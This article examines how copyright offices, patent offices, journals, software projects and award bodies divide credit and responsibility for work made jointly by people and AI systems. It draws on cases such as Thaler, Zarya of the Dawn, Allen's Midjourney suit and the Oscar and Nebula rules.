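# Dividing credit and responsibility between people and AI in jointly made work

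## What is divided when people and AI make something together

In 2026, people produce much of their writing, designs, proofs and software together with an artificial intelligence (AI) system, usually a large language model, which is a program that generates text or computer code in reply to written instructions. Institutions wrote their rules about credit, ownership and blame for human makers, and many are now adapting them. A copyright office must decide which parts of a jointly made work an applicant may claim. A prize jury must decide whether a novel is human enough to win. A journal must decide who may be listed as an author, and a software project must decide who is responsible for code that no person typed. These institutions reach different answers, partly because they are answering different questions.

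An invented case shows how the questions can have different answers. A software engineer asks a model for a change to a company's payment system, and the model writes 400 lines of code. The engineer rewrites 20 of them, reads half of the other 380, sees nothing wrong and signs off on the change, stating by name that they take responsibility for it. The company puts the code into use.

The model produced 95 per cent of the lines and the engineer 5 per cent. This is a crude measure of who produced the change, because the engineer's 20 rewritten lines might hold the one idea that makes it work, and the engineer also chose and described the task.

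The employer probably owns the code, so far as anyone does. Rights in code that employees write at work usually go to the company, but US copyright law protects only what a human authored, so most of the 380 lines may have no copyright.

When an engineer submits a change written with AI after reading only half of it, a manager can reasonably thank the engineer for having it ready by Tuesday. But a colleague who compliments the engineer on an elegant routine in the unread half is mistaken.

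Suppose a fault in one of the unread lines charges customers twice. The engineer is responsible because they signed for all 400 lines, even though no human had read 190 of them before they went into use.

The same change is therefore 5 per cent human if only writing lines counts, a little over half human if reading them counts too, and entirely covered by a human signature. All three figures are correct, so anyone who asks how much of the change is the engineer's has to specify which measure they mean.

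### Origin, verification, answerability and credit

Origin means who or what produced a given part of a work. For lines of code this is often a plain matter of fact, but the question applies equally to less visible parts, such as the plan and the choice of problem. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, points out that a person may write every sentence of a text while an AI system shapes its central angle, and that a system may generate most of a text while only carrying out a plan the person had already formed. Counting the sentences each produced would miss the system's contribution in the first case and the person's in the second.

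Verification is the checking of a work, regardless of who checks it or where the work came from. The engineer verified 190 lines by reading them, but a colleague, an automated test or a second model could also have verified them. Checks vary in thoroughness, from a glance for obvious faults to working out what the code will do when a bank's server fails to reply. Checking does not change a work's origin, so the lines the engineer read are still the model's. Writing something is also not the same as checking it, and the double charge could just as well have come from the 20 lines the engineer wrote.

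Answerability is the position of a person who must explain, defend and correct a work or decision. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship and generative AI, bases authorship on answerability. It describes the creator as someone able to defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences. This description combines a duty with an ability, but a person can have one without the other. The engineer has a duty to answer for 400 lines but, on a generous view, is able to answer for only 210. Ye uses the term "unowned judgment" for an AI-shaped judgment that no accountable person can answer for.

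Credit is recognition for a work, such as a byline, a prize or a promotion. Each community decides what to give it for. Examiners give it for origin, since they want to know what the candidate can produce, while a newspaper may credit an editor chiefly for verification. Like credit, ownership is something an institution grants based on other facts, and copyright law grants it mainly based on origin.

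For a long time, one name could stand for all of this. A person who wrote a proof or a computer routine usually had to understand it to write it, had checked much of it along the way, and could answer questions about it afterwards, so readers could infer these things from the byline. Colleagues who saw the person contribute gave this inference further support. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), the proposal for a research workshop on collaboration through AI agents, calls this "witnessed contribution", meaning that other people were present when someone made a contribution, recognised it as that person's judgment, and could argue with it.

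The bundle had exceptions well before AI. Politicians have put their names to speeches written by other people, and physicists have put theirs to papers that hardly any of them could defend alone. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, cites the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and lists nearly three thousand people at the end. But a ghostwriter understands the speech, and each part of the Higgs analysis was presumably understood by at least one physicist. Perhaps no one understands the engineer's 190 lines.

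In a thought experiment from the same post, a researcher and a student write a paper together by email, with equal effort, and the researcher then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. The post concludes that the student should come off the author list, but that it would feel strange to publish the paper as the researcher's alone. It would feel strange because a single name would be right about who can answer for the paper, since only the researcher can defend it, but misleading about its origin, since much of the thinking came from elsewhere. A byline can't record that difference, but a disclosure (a statement that AI was used) can if it describes what the AI did.

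*Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text, argues that contributions can be spread across people and tools while responsibility for the whole manuscript stays with one person. It uses itself as the example. Its author, a mathematical scientist, developed it in exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. The argument is surely right as a claim about duty, since laboratory heads and newspaper editors have long answered for things that others made.

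The difficulty is with a person's ability to take responsibility. Imteyaz and colleagues observe that a worker may have prompted, reviewed and accepted everything and still lack an authorship "that could survive scrutiny". *Who Wrote This?* reports that its author evaluated, revised and verified the material. The engineer could say that of only about half the code. Yet their two statements of responsibility would look the same to a reader, so there is good reason to want some evidence behind them.

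### The four parts of a partial-credit rule

A partial-credit rule recognises the human part of a mixed work and treats the AI part differently. Every such rule must settle four things, even if its drafters don't state them all.

A rule for dividing credit or responsibility needs a unit, which is either the whole work or each component. If the unit is the whole work, an engineer's code change passes or fails as one piece. If it is the component, 20 lines can pass while the other 380 fail. The rule also needs a test, which might be whether a human wrote the unit, whether the human share is large enough, or whether somebody can explain it. Evidence that the unit meets the test may be only the applicant's word, or it may be a provenance record (a log of prompts, drafts and edits), a score from a detection program, or an interview. Finally, the rule needs a consequence: the person gains or loses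 a legal right, a prize, a place on the byline, or a share of any of these.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes a way to judge a mathematics paper as a human research contribution. The unit is the component, and the test is whether standard AI tools can reproduce it. The evidence is a disclosure that lists what AI did by function, such as retrieving literature, searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof. The consequence is that the evaluator subtracts every reproducible component and credits the indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts or taking responsibility for the mathematics.

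Guo would subtract a reproducible component even if a human had worked it out by hand, so a mathematician who spends a month on a lemma that a standard model can prove would get no credit for it. This may suit a hiring committee that wants to know what a candidate adds to the tools everyone has, but it suits students much less well, because they learn by proving such lemmas.

A disclosure is also poor evidence for this test, because it describes what the tools did in this paper, while the test depends on what they could have done. An evaluator would have to run the tools to find that out, and the result would depend on the date, because standard tools may be able to produce a component one year that they couldn't produce the year before.

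Applying Guo's rule to the payment system would subtract the model's 380 lines, and perhaps the engineer's 20 as well if a better prompt would have produced them. That would leave the choice of task and the acceptance of responsibility, and the engineer accepted responsibility with nearly half of the code unread.

The engineer's change would pass in full if the unit were the whole change, the test were whether a named person takes responsibility for it, and the evidence were a signature. The sign-off rule of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, works roughly like this. It is hardly a partial-credit rule, since it does not divide the work.

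*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how developers review AI-written code, reports that open-source projects' policies generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Disclosure concerns the code's origin, and accountability concerns who answers for it. Human involvement is the vaguest requirement. It might mean that a person verified the code, or only that a person was present. The engineer who read half the code would meet the requirement on the weaker reading.

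### What a signature is evidence of

People rely on signatures because they cannot redo the work themselves. Whoever runs the payment system takes the engineer's name as a sign that someone understood the change and checked it. This was fair evidence when 400 working lines took a programmer days of thought. Now a model can produce them in minutes, and the engineer can sign without understanding or checking them. Dividing credit and blame therefore becomes a problem of oversight, meaning whether anyone can notice when an AI system has done something wrong.

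Records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, give some idea of how much checking takes place. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) written by AI agents. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and 84 per cent had none by a human.

These figures may undercount human review, because a maintainer can read a change closely without leaving a record. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people reviewed roughly 30 per cent of both human-written and agent-written pull requests, so the data do not show that reviewers neglect AI code in particular. Still, a missing review matters more when an agent wrote the change, because it may mean that no person has considered the change at all.

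Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless". That seems too strong, because the engineer's signature still settles who has to explain the double charge and put it right, and Bodkin and colleagues themselves cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more. But such a signature loses its value as evidence that someone has understood the work. They propose that whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI performed, and that independent auditors may test the people responsible by asking them to explain it without AI help.

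Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work when it is too difficult, or there is too much of it, for people to judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions. The first, from 2016, is about using limited human oversight effectively in training AI models. The second, from 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

Any competent programmer could have read the engineer's unread lines in an afternoon, but not if forty more such changes arrived the same week. Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

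People already make a large amount of work with AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked by hand the 152 new papers posted in two research areas on a public preprint server during one week of September 2026. In 34.9 per cent of them, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. Another 55.9 per cent had no statement about AI, and De Bie thinks the reported share is probably an underestimate.

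## Copyright and patent offices: claiming only the human part

In the United States, copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and distribute a work as soon as the author writes it down or records it. The owner generally has to register the work with the U.S. Copyright Office before suing anyone for copying it. If the owner has a certificate of registration, a court will presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true.

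Registration gives people partial credit for work they make with AI. The office considers whether a human authored each component, relying mostly on the applicant's own account. If the application succeeds, the certificate covers only the human-authored components.

### The human authorship requirement

The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" without defining an author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) explains why the Office takes "author" to mean a human being. One appeals court had already ruled against a monkey that took photographs. In a case about a book whose words supposedly came from spirits, the same court had held that copyright could protect the human selection and arrangement of the revelations but not the revelations themselves. The Office now treats AI output in a similar way.

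Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the requirement directly by applying to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid*, a law firm's note on the case, he stated that a machine had created the picture autonomously. The Office accepted his account and refused registration. In March 2025 a federal appeal court upheld the refusal, reasoning that much of the Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

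Thaler lost on his own evidence, and someone who submitted the same picture under their own name without mentioning the machine might well have obtained a certificate. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) points out that the appeal court did not decide how much human direction would have been enough, because Thaler claimed none.

Older cases about people who hire others give some guidance on that. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so an author is generally the person who turns the idea into a definite text, picture or program. In a 1989 case, a woman had told programmers what tasks a piece of software should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she was not an author, because she had described the program but written none of it. The engineer who asked a model for a change to a payment system is in much the same position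 with the 380 lines the model wrote.

A person can be an author without doing the physical work. In 1991 a court accepted that a man could be the author of a map a printing firm had prepared for him, because he directed the work in specific detail and the printers did only "simple transcription". The dispute over AI is largely about whether a model is more like the printers or the programmers.

### From application to certificate

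Under the 2023 guidance, applicants must disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They must use the Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no field for excluding material. They name the human author on the form, and should not list an AI system or the company behind it as an author merely because they used it.

The applicant describes the human contribution, such as the text of a book or the selection and arrangement of its pictures, in a field headed "Author Created". If the work contains more than a de minimis (legally negligible) amount of AI-generated content, the applicant disclaims that content in another field, "Material Excluded". An applicant who doesn't know how to fill in the form can state that the work contains AI-generated material and wait for the examiner to get in touch.

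The Office has not set a percentage for de minimis. It applied the same threshold to other unclaimable material long before generative AI, and the guidance gives brief quotations and short phrases as examples of what applicants need not exclude. A disclaimer can be a few words long, and the applicant need not list the tools or work out what proportion of the work each one produced.

The threshold applies to what remains in the finished work. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office's report on which AI-assisted works copyright can protect, concludes that using a model to brainstorm or draft an outline should not affect the copyright in a text that a person then writes. Ye's example, in which a person writes every sentence but a model supplies the central angle, would therefore need no disclaimer. The form records the origin of expression, and a model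 can greatly influence a work without contributing any of its expression.

If the engineer's employer registered the payment code, it could claim the 20 rewritten lines, provided they were creative enough, and would exclude the other 380 as AI-generated.

The examiner may ask questions before deciding, and the Office may annotate the certificate to clarify its scope. Owners who did not mention AI material in an earlier application should file a supplementary registration to correct the public record. If they do not, the Office may cancel the registration. A court hearing an infringement case may also disregard the registration, but only if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration if it had known the truth.

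### Why the Office does not accept prompts alone

The most disputed conclusion of the 2025 report is that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. The Office regards a prompt as an instruction that conveys an idea, and holds that the AI system determines how to express it.

To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified fog, lighting, camera framing and "highly detailed wood". Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but left out the wood. It also filled in everything the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added an incongruous human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

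In comments on the Office's plans, the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person who instructs a system in enough detail for the output to reflect their own original conception should count as the output's author. The Office replied that even a highly detailed prompt does not control how the system processes it, and noted that some systems rewrite prompts internally before acting on them.

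Others argued over whether repeatedly revising a prompt could amount to authorship. A publishers' association compared the user to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until the picture matches the vision. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared the process to spinning a roulette wheel until a result pleases the user. The Office sided with the Guild. US copyright does not reward effort as such, and in the Office's view each revised prompt only produces another chance result. The Office also declined to treat choosing one output from several as authorship.

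The roulette comparison fits a system that starts afresh with every prompt much better than one that lets a user keep a picture and ask for the lamp to be moved to the left. The Office based its conclusion on the technology of the time and accepted that prompts might one day give users sufficient control. In its 2023 guidance, it had been stricter about follow-up instructions, reasoning that the system still determines how to carry them out.

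### What applicants claimed and what they received

Kristina Kashtanova, an artist, registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* without telling the US Copyright Office that the image generator Midjourney had made its pictures. When the Office found out, it began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In February 2023 the Office decided to replace the certificate with a narrower one, which covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures. The individual pictures have no protection, so a competitor may be free to reuse one of them, but not to reproduce the comic.

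Kashtanova later obtained a certificate for a single AI-generated picture, *Rose Enigma*, by first drawing a mask-like face with roses. Kashtanova gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt asking for a realistic cyborg woman. The outline of the mask and the positions of the leaves and stems survived in the result. Kashtanova disclaimed all the non-human expression, including the lighting and the three-dimensional rendering. The Office registered the human part so far as it was "clearly perceptible in the deposit and separable from the non-human expression".

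The Office has even registered a picture that a model drew entirely, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of Invoke, which makes AI image-editing software, started with a generated picture and made about 35 edits by inpainting, in which the user marks a region and the model redraws only that region. The Office at first refused registration, but changed its mind in January 2025 after Invoke supplied a time-lapse video of the editing. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

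Keirsey's edits were prompts, so the Office evidently does not object to prompting as such. Keirsey could decide where each element went and keep the rest of the picture fixed. The 2025 report draws the same distinction in describing Midjourney's tools for regenerating one region of an image, which it says can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements. The video gave the Office something to examine besides the applicant's word, although process logs have limits as evidence.

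In 2022 Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. That September he applied to register it with the U.S. Copyright Office, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The Office learned from news coverage of the prize that he had used Midjourney. It gives its account of what followed in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, a court brief filed in January 2026.

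Allen told the examiner that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced a grid of four images, and he could ask for four variations on any that he liked. He eventually accepted one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He said his prompts included terms for the genre, tone, colours and composition. He refused to reveal their wording, saying that this could have "the effect of explaining a magic trick".

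The examiner found that Allen had added some creative authorship of his own and offered to consider registering it if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application because he insisted on claiming the whole picture. It upheld the refusal twice when he asked it to reconsider, the second time in September 2023.

### Jason Allen's camera argument

Allen sued in September 2024. He argues that using Midjourney is like using a camera, and the comparison is a strong one. A photographer who takes a picture of a busy street records faces, shadows and shop signs that they did not arrange and may not have noticed. The camera does the physical work, and the best detail may be there by luck. The photographer can still register the picture without proving how much of it they controlled or disclaiming the parts they did not. Allen had a scene in mind and spent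 624 rounds working towards it, which is arguably more deliberate than taking a snapshot.

Some precedent supports Allen. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a studio portrait, rejecting a company's argument that a photograph was only a machine's reproduction of what stood before it. In 1951 another court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental result and copyright it. Allen argues that artists may therefore claim outcomes they did not intend, and that the Copyright Office holds AI users to a standard of control it has never applied to photographers.

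The U.S. Copyright Office answers that the 1884 decision protected the photographer's own choices in posing the sitter, selecting the costume and draperies, and arranging the light. The appeal court whose rulings bind the Colorado court later confirmed that copyright protects a photograph only to the extent that it reflects such choices. Allen did not show that his prompts had determined details of that kind. For instance, he did not claim to have specified the number of figures, their particular dresses or where the light came from.

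The Office also argues that copyright in a photograph covers only some elements of the image. It cites a case in which the court held that copyright in a picture of a girl riding on her father's shoulders outside a church did not extend to the pose, the clothes or the church. If a photographer cannot claim what was already in front of the camera, the comparison with photography supports leaving the Midjourney image out of Allen's claim.

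The Office says that the engraver's accidental slip was still the engraver's own work, whereas Allen wants to adopt something that Midjourney made. It treats the randomness of Midjourney's output as evidence of how much the system contributed. In one example from the record, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. The Office also finds no evidence in the record that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last one. At each stage he could only take the whole image or try again.

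This last point seems to be the best answer to the camera argument. A photographer who dislikes the light can wait for it to change or move the sitter, while keeping everything else the same. Allen had no comparable way to change one element, at least before he opened Photoshop.

The Office's reply is weaker where it argues that any written description of a complex image will leave out important elements, which the system must fill in however long the prompt is. But a photographer doesn't specify every element either, and the Office does not refuse photographs for that reason.

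Another complaint is that photographers never have to file a disclaimer. The Office's practice partly answers this, because applicants need not disclaim obvious material. Viewers can see that the photographer did not build the church, but they cannot tell from looking at *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* which parts came from Midjourney, so they need a disclaimer to know.

Allen's case is a poor test of how much prompting could achieve, because he withheld the prompts. The Office also notes that the case does not concern the models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. And because the court is reviewing an agency's decision, it has to decide whether the Office acted arbitrarily or contrary to law on the record the Office had. In the Office's view, even if Allen wins, it would only have to reconsider his application.

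The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no decision appears to have been reported by early December.

### A photograph in the style of Van Gogh

A second suit, also apparently undecided, may pose a harder problem for the Office. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset and used an AI painting app called RAGHAV to render the photo in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, and Sahni sued on 8 May 2026. PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) reports his argument that he supplied "the baseline creative elements".

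Sahni began with his own work, as Kashtanova did with *Rose Enigma*. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report distinguishes the two cases by what a viewer can see, and finds that *Suryast* does not clearly show the photograph used to make it. IP & Media Law Updates disagrees because it considers both the photograph and the choice of style directly perceptible in the picture. It also finds it unclear what the Office would want Sahni to disclaim.

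The choice of style is probably the weaker of these two contributions, because a style is an idea that anyone may use. The photograph is much stronger if its composition, which is Sahni's own expression, survived the conversion. But the app repainted the entire surface, so the human and machine contributions occupy the same brushstrokes. This makes it hard to grant rights by component, as one can for a comic book, where the text and pictures are separate.

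### Courts and copyright offices elsewhere

A Chinese court has accepted an argument much like Allen's. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that copyright protected a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that the man who made it was its author. The court also required authors to be human, but it found that his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments showed intellectual achievement and gave the picture a personal expression. The court in effect treated this kind of repeated refinement as authorship, while the US Office compares it to rolling dice.

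The decision does not bind other Chinese courts, and later rulings have both granted and denied protection. A court in Changshu protected a picture whose maker had refined it through repeated prompting and then edited it in Photoshop. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair. In a case it publicised in September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court itself turned down a claimant who could not produce records of how an image was made and offered only a later reconstruction.

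These rulings leave the principle of *Li v. Liu* in place but make its application depend on evidence. A claimant who had entered 624 prompts and refused to show them would probably fare badly in Beijing too, though one who had kept them as evidence would have a far better chance there than in Washington.

Other countries also give prompting more weight. Under Japan's guidelines of May 2024, as the 2025 report summarises them, each case depends on factors that include the amount and content of the prompts and the number of attempts. Mishra (2026) explains in *Who owns the machine's imagination?* that in India the author of a computer-generated work is the person who "causes the work to be created". That definition seems to fit a person who gives instructions better than the American definition does.

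India has not accepted machines as authors, though. Its copyright office registered *Suryast* with the app as Sahni's co-author, then reversed that decision. Mishra reports that the office left Sahni as sole author, but the US report mentions a notice withdrawing the registration. According to Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, the Indian office also rejected Thaler's application after he refused to amend the entry naming his AI system as the author. Thaler has appealed to the Delhi High Court.

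### Patents and the question of who conceived the invention

A patent protects an invention, such as a drug or a mechanism. US law likewise requires the inventor to be human, as a federal appeals court held in 2022 in another case that Thaler brought. The inventor is the person who conceived the invention. To conceive it, a person must form in their mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Copyright, by contrast, does not protect ideas, so a person who gives a model an exact technical solution to turn into code might be the inventor of the solution without being the author of the code.

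In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance for inventions made with AI. It took the test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case, and applied it to a person working with an AI system. The test requires each person to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining well-known concepts or the state of the art. Under the guidance, someone who merely presented a problem to the system would not qualify as an inventor, but someone who constructed a prompt to draw out a particular solution might.

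The patent office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. The office reasoned that a tool cannot be a joint inventor, so the Pannu factors, which test each joint inventor's contribution, do not apply to one person using AI. They still apply when two or more people work together. For a person working alone with AI, the office asks only whether that person conceived the invention.

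Requiring a complete conception may be formally stricter than requiring a significant contribution, but it is probably easier to satisfy in practice. Patent examiners generally accept the inventors named in an application, and under the new guidance they are no longer directed to weigh the human contribution against what the system did.

Suppose a chemist asks a model for a compound that blocks an enzyme, and the model proposes one that works. The chemist fully understands the proposal and confirms it in the laboratory. The chemist is the inventor if understanding a complete idea counts as conceiving it, but there may be no inventor if conception means having the idea first. Patent law has long refused to treat a person who learns of a finished invention from someone else as its inventor, but if the model is described as laboratory equipment, it is hard to say that the chemist learned of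 the compound from someone else.

Whichever answer prevails will apply to the whole invention. A patent applicant has no equivalent of the copyright disclaimer, so nobody has to record that the chemist devised the dosage but got the molecule from the model. The patent office doesn't have to divide the work, but the public learns less about where the invention came from.

### A public record that depends on candour

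Copyright registration does produce such a record. The U.S. Copyright Office reported in January 2026 that it had granted thousands of registrations for works made using AI, up from hundreds a year earlier. The records are searchable, and a publisher or court can learn from a well-drafted disclaimer that part of a work has no protection. The disclaimer also protects the owner, because an opponent has less to challenge when the certificate covers only what the owner made.

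However, the record lacks detail. An entry such as "artwork generated by artificial intelligence" does not identify which artwork, so exactly where the human part ends may remain unclear until a lawsuit settles it.

Its accuracy also depends heavily on applicants who have a reason not to disclose AI material. The Office handles about half a million applications a year and relies mainly on what applicants tell it. An applicant who discloses the AI material receives a narrower certificate than one who conceals it, who may receive a certificate for the whole work that a court will presume is correct. The penalties matter only if somebody discovers the omission, and Allen's came to light because his picture had won a prize and made the national news. Most registered works get no such attention, so the known omissions are probably a small part of the total.

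Even a fully candid application records only who or what wrote each part of the code. It would look the same whether the engineer had read all of the model's 380 lines or none of them, so the payment company's customers cannot learn from it whether anyone checked the code that charges them. Disclaiming authorship of those lines also would not excuse the company from refunding a double charge.

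## Awards: how much human authorship a winner must show

Prize organisers can reward whatever they like, so a picture can win a prize and still be refused copyright registration, as happened with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Most organisers want to honour people, so they now have to decide how much of a winning work a person must have made. Some ban any use of generative AI. Others set a minimum human contribution or let voters judge how far a human led the work.

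### The Academy Awards

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which gives the Oscars, at first let voters decide how much human authorship a winner must show. In *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025), it announced that generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", but that voters should consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship".

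These two statements are hard to reconcile. If voters mark a film down because a model did much of the creative work, using the tool has harmed the film's chances. The Academy probably meant that using AI should count against a film only if the filmmakers handed over the creative decisions. Voters had little information to judge this by, because the Academy did not require filmmakers to disclose their use of AI, as Rottenberg notes in *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship*.

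The rules for the 99th awards, which cover films released in 2026, keep this wording and add firmer conditions for acting and writing. Under the Academy's *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), an acting role must appear in the film's legal billing and be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays must be human-authored. The Academy may also ask for more information about how filmmakers used AI and what humans contributed.

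The acting rule excludes Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated performer discussed in NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). It would probably not have affected Adrien Brody, who won Best Actor in 2025 for *The Brutalist*. The filmmakers used AI to refine his Hungarian pronunciation, but he performed the role.

*As Deep as the Grave*, a forthcoming film with an AI-generated likeness of the late Val Kilmer, is a harder case. Mouriquand reports in *Oscars* that the Academy would not say whether the role could qualify and plans to review it individually. Consent from Kilmer's family would not be enough, because the rule also requires a human to have performed the role.

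The use of AI has also kept a film out of consideration for Best Animated Feature, apparently under a rule that doesn't mention AI. The Academy's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026) lists 38 films but omits *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film that the YouTuber Zack London made with generative AI. Martins (2026), in *O primeiro filme feito com IA não participará do Oscar*, explains that the category requires movement created by human means for at least 75 per cent of a feature's running time.

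London wrote the screenplay, actors provided the voices, and 30 to 35 people worked on the film, but generative models produced the characters' movements. The Academy has not given a detailed reason for leaving the film out, though the movement rule is the likely reason. If so, the Academy does not regard movement as human-made merely because a person prompted it, which is close to the Copyright Office's view of pictures.

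El Khyat (2026) reports in *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* that the producer, Edward Saatchi, intends to appeal. That may be difficult, since the Academy's full rules for the 98th awards (2025) allowed no appeals. The team has also entered the film for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects. The film could still be eligible for its screenplay, which a human wrote, although its animation does not qualify.

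### The Grammys' minimum

The Recording Academy, which gives the Grammy Awards for music, has required a minimum human contribution since its 66th awards. Under its *69th Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), a work with AI material is eligible if the human authorship is "meaningful and more than de minimis". The rulebook defines de minimis as "so minor as to merit disregard".

The Copyright Office applies this threshold to the AI material in a work, whereas the Grammys apply it to the human material, so a song that is mostly AI-generated could qualify for a Grammy. The rulebook does not require the human contribution to exceed the AI's, although Hypebeast's *AI-Generated Music Can Now Win A Grammy* described the original rule that way.

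The human contribution must also be relevant to the category. If a person writes a song and a model sings it, the song can compete for a songwriting award but not for a vocal performance award. In the songwriting categories, the human part may be in "the music and/or lyrics", so a person's melody could make a song with machine-written words eligible. Whoever is responsible for the AI material cannot win an award for that portion. The Grammys treat samples similarly. A song that borrows from an older recording can win a songwriting award, but whoever wrote the borrowed part does not share it.

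The rulebook does not specify how much authorship is meaningful, or whether writing a prompt counts. Harvey Mason Jr., the Recording Academy's chief executive, said in 2023 that it would not reward "someone who just prompted AI", as MyJoyOnline reported. The Academy can demand information from entrants, disqualify an entry at its sole discretion, and revoke a Grammy if it later finds the entry broke the rules.

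### How the Nebula Awards came to ban AI

SFWA, an association of science fiction and fantasy writers, gives the Nebula Awards. On 19 December 2025 it announced a permissive rule in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025). A vice president of SFWA summed up the board's approach as "Trust the voters". Only works "wholly written" with large language models would be ineligible. Finalists who had used a model at any point in the writing would have to disclose it, and voters would see on the ballot what the model had done.

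Many writers were furious, and the board reversed itself within hours. Ristau (2025) announced in *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* that works written "either wholly or partially" by a language model were now ineligible. Authors must still disclose any use of a model during the writing process, but SFWA will disqualify any work with such a disclosure.

The writer Jason Sanford objected that a ballot has limited places, so every partly AI-written finalist keeps a human-written story off it. Telling voters about the AI would not help, because the human author would already have lost the place.

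*Advocacy Corner* (SFWA, 2026) gives more detailed guidance. An author may not use generative AI to create "any draft language", or ask a model to make a passage more aggressive in tone. Spellcheckers, rule-based editing tools and database searches are generally acceptable. The examples don't cover a writer who gets plot ideas from a model and then writes every sentence alone. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether planning is part of "the writing process". SFWA's survey of writers listed, as one possible opinion, that AI is fine for brainstorming because only the words on the page matter.

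SFWA accepts that it cannot always tell whether an author used a language model, and it relies on authors' good-faith statements. An author who disagrees with a ruling can appeal to a rules committee and then to the board.

### A prize withdrawn: *Clair Obscur*

The Indie Game Awards enforced a similar ban against *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by Sandfall Interactive, on 20 December 2025, the day after SFWA's reversal. Two days earlier, they had named it the year's best independent game and best debut. The organisers barred any game "developed using generative AI", and Sandfall's representatives had agreed when they entered the game that they had used none.

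Some AI-generated images were in the game when it went on sale in April 2025. The A.V. Club describes screenshots of a pillar covered in posters with generated text and pictures. Sandfall replaced the images within five days of the launch, according to GamesBeat. The studio said it had briefly experimented with AI in 2022 and had accidentally left a placeholder in the finished game. It had told the Spanish newspaper *El País* in July that it had used "some, not much" generative AI.

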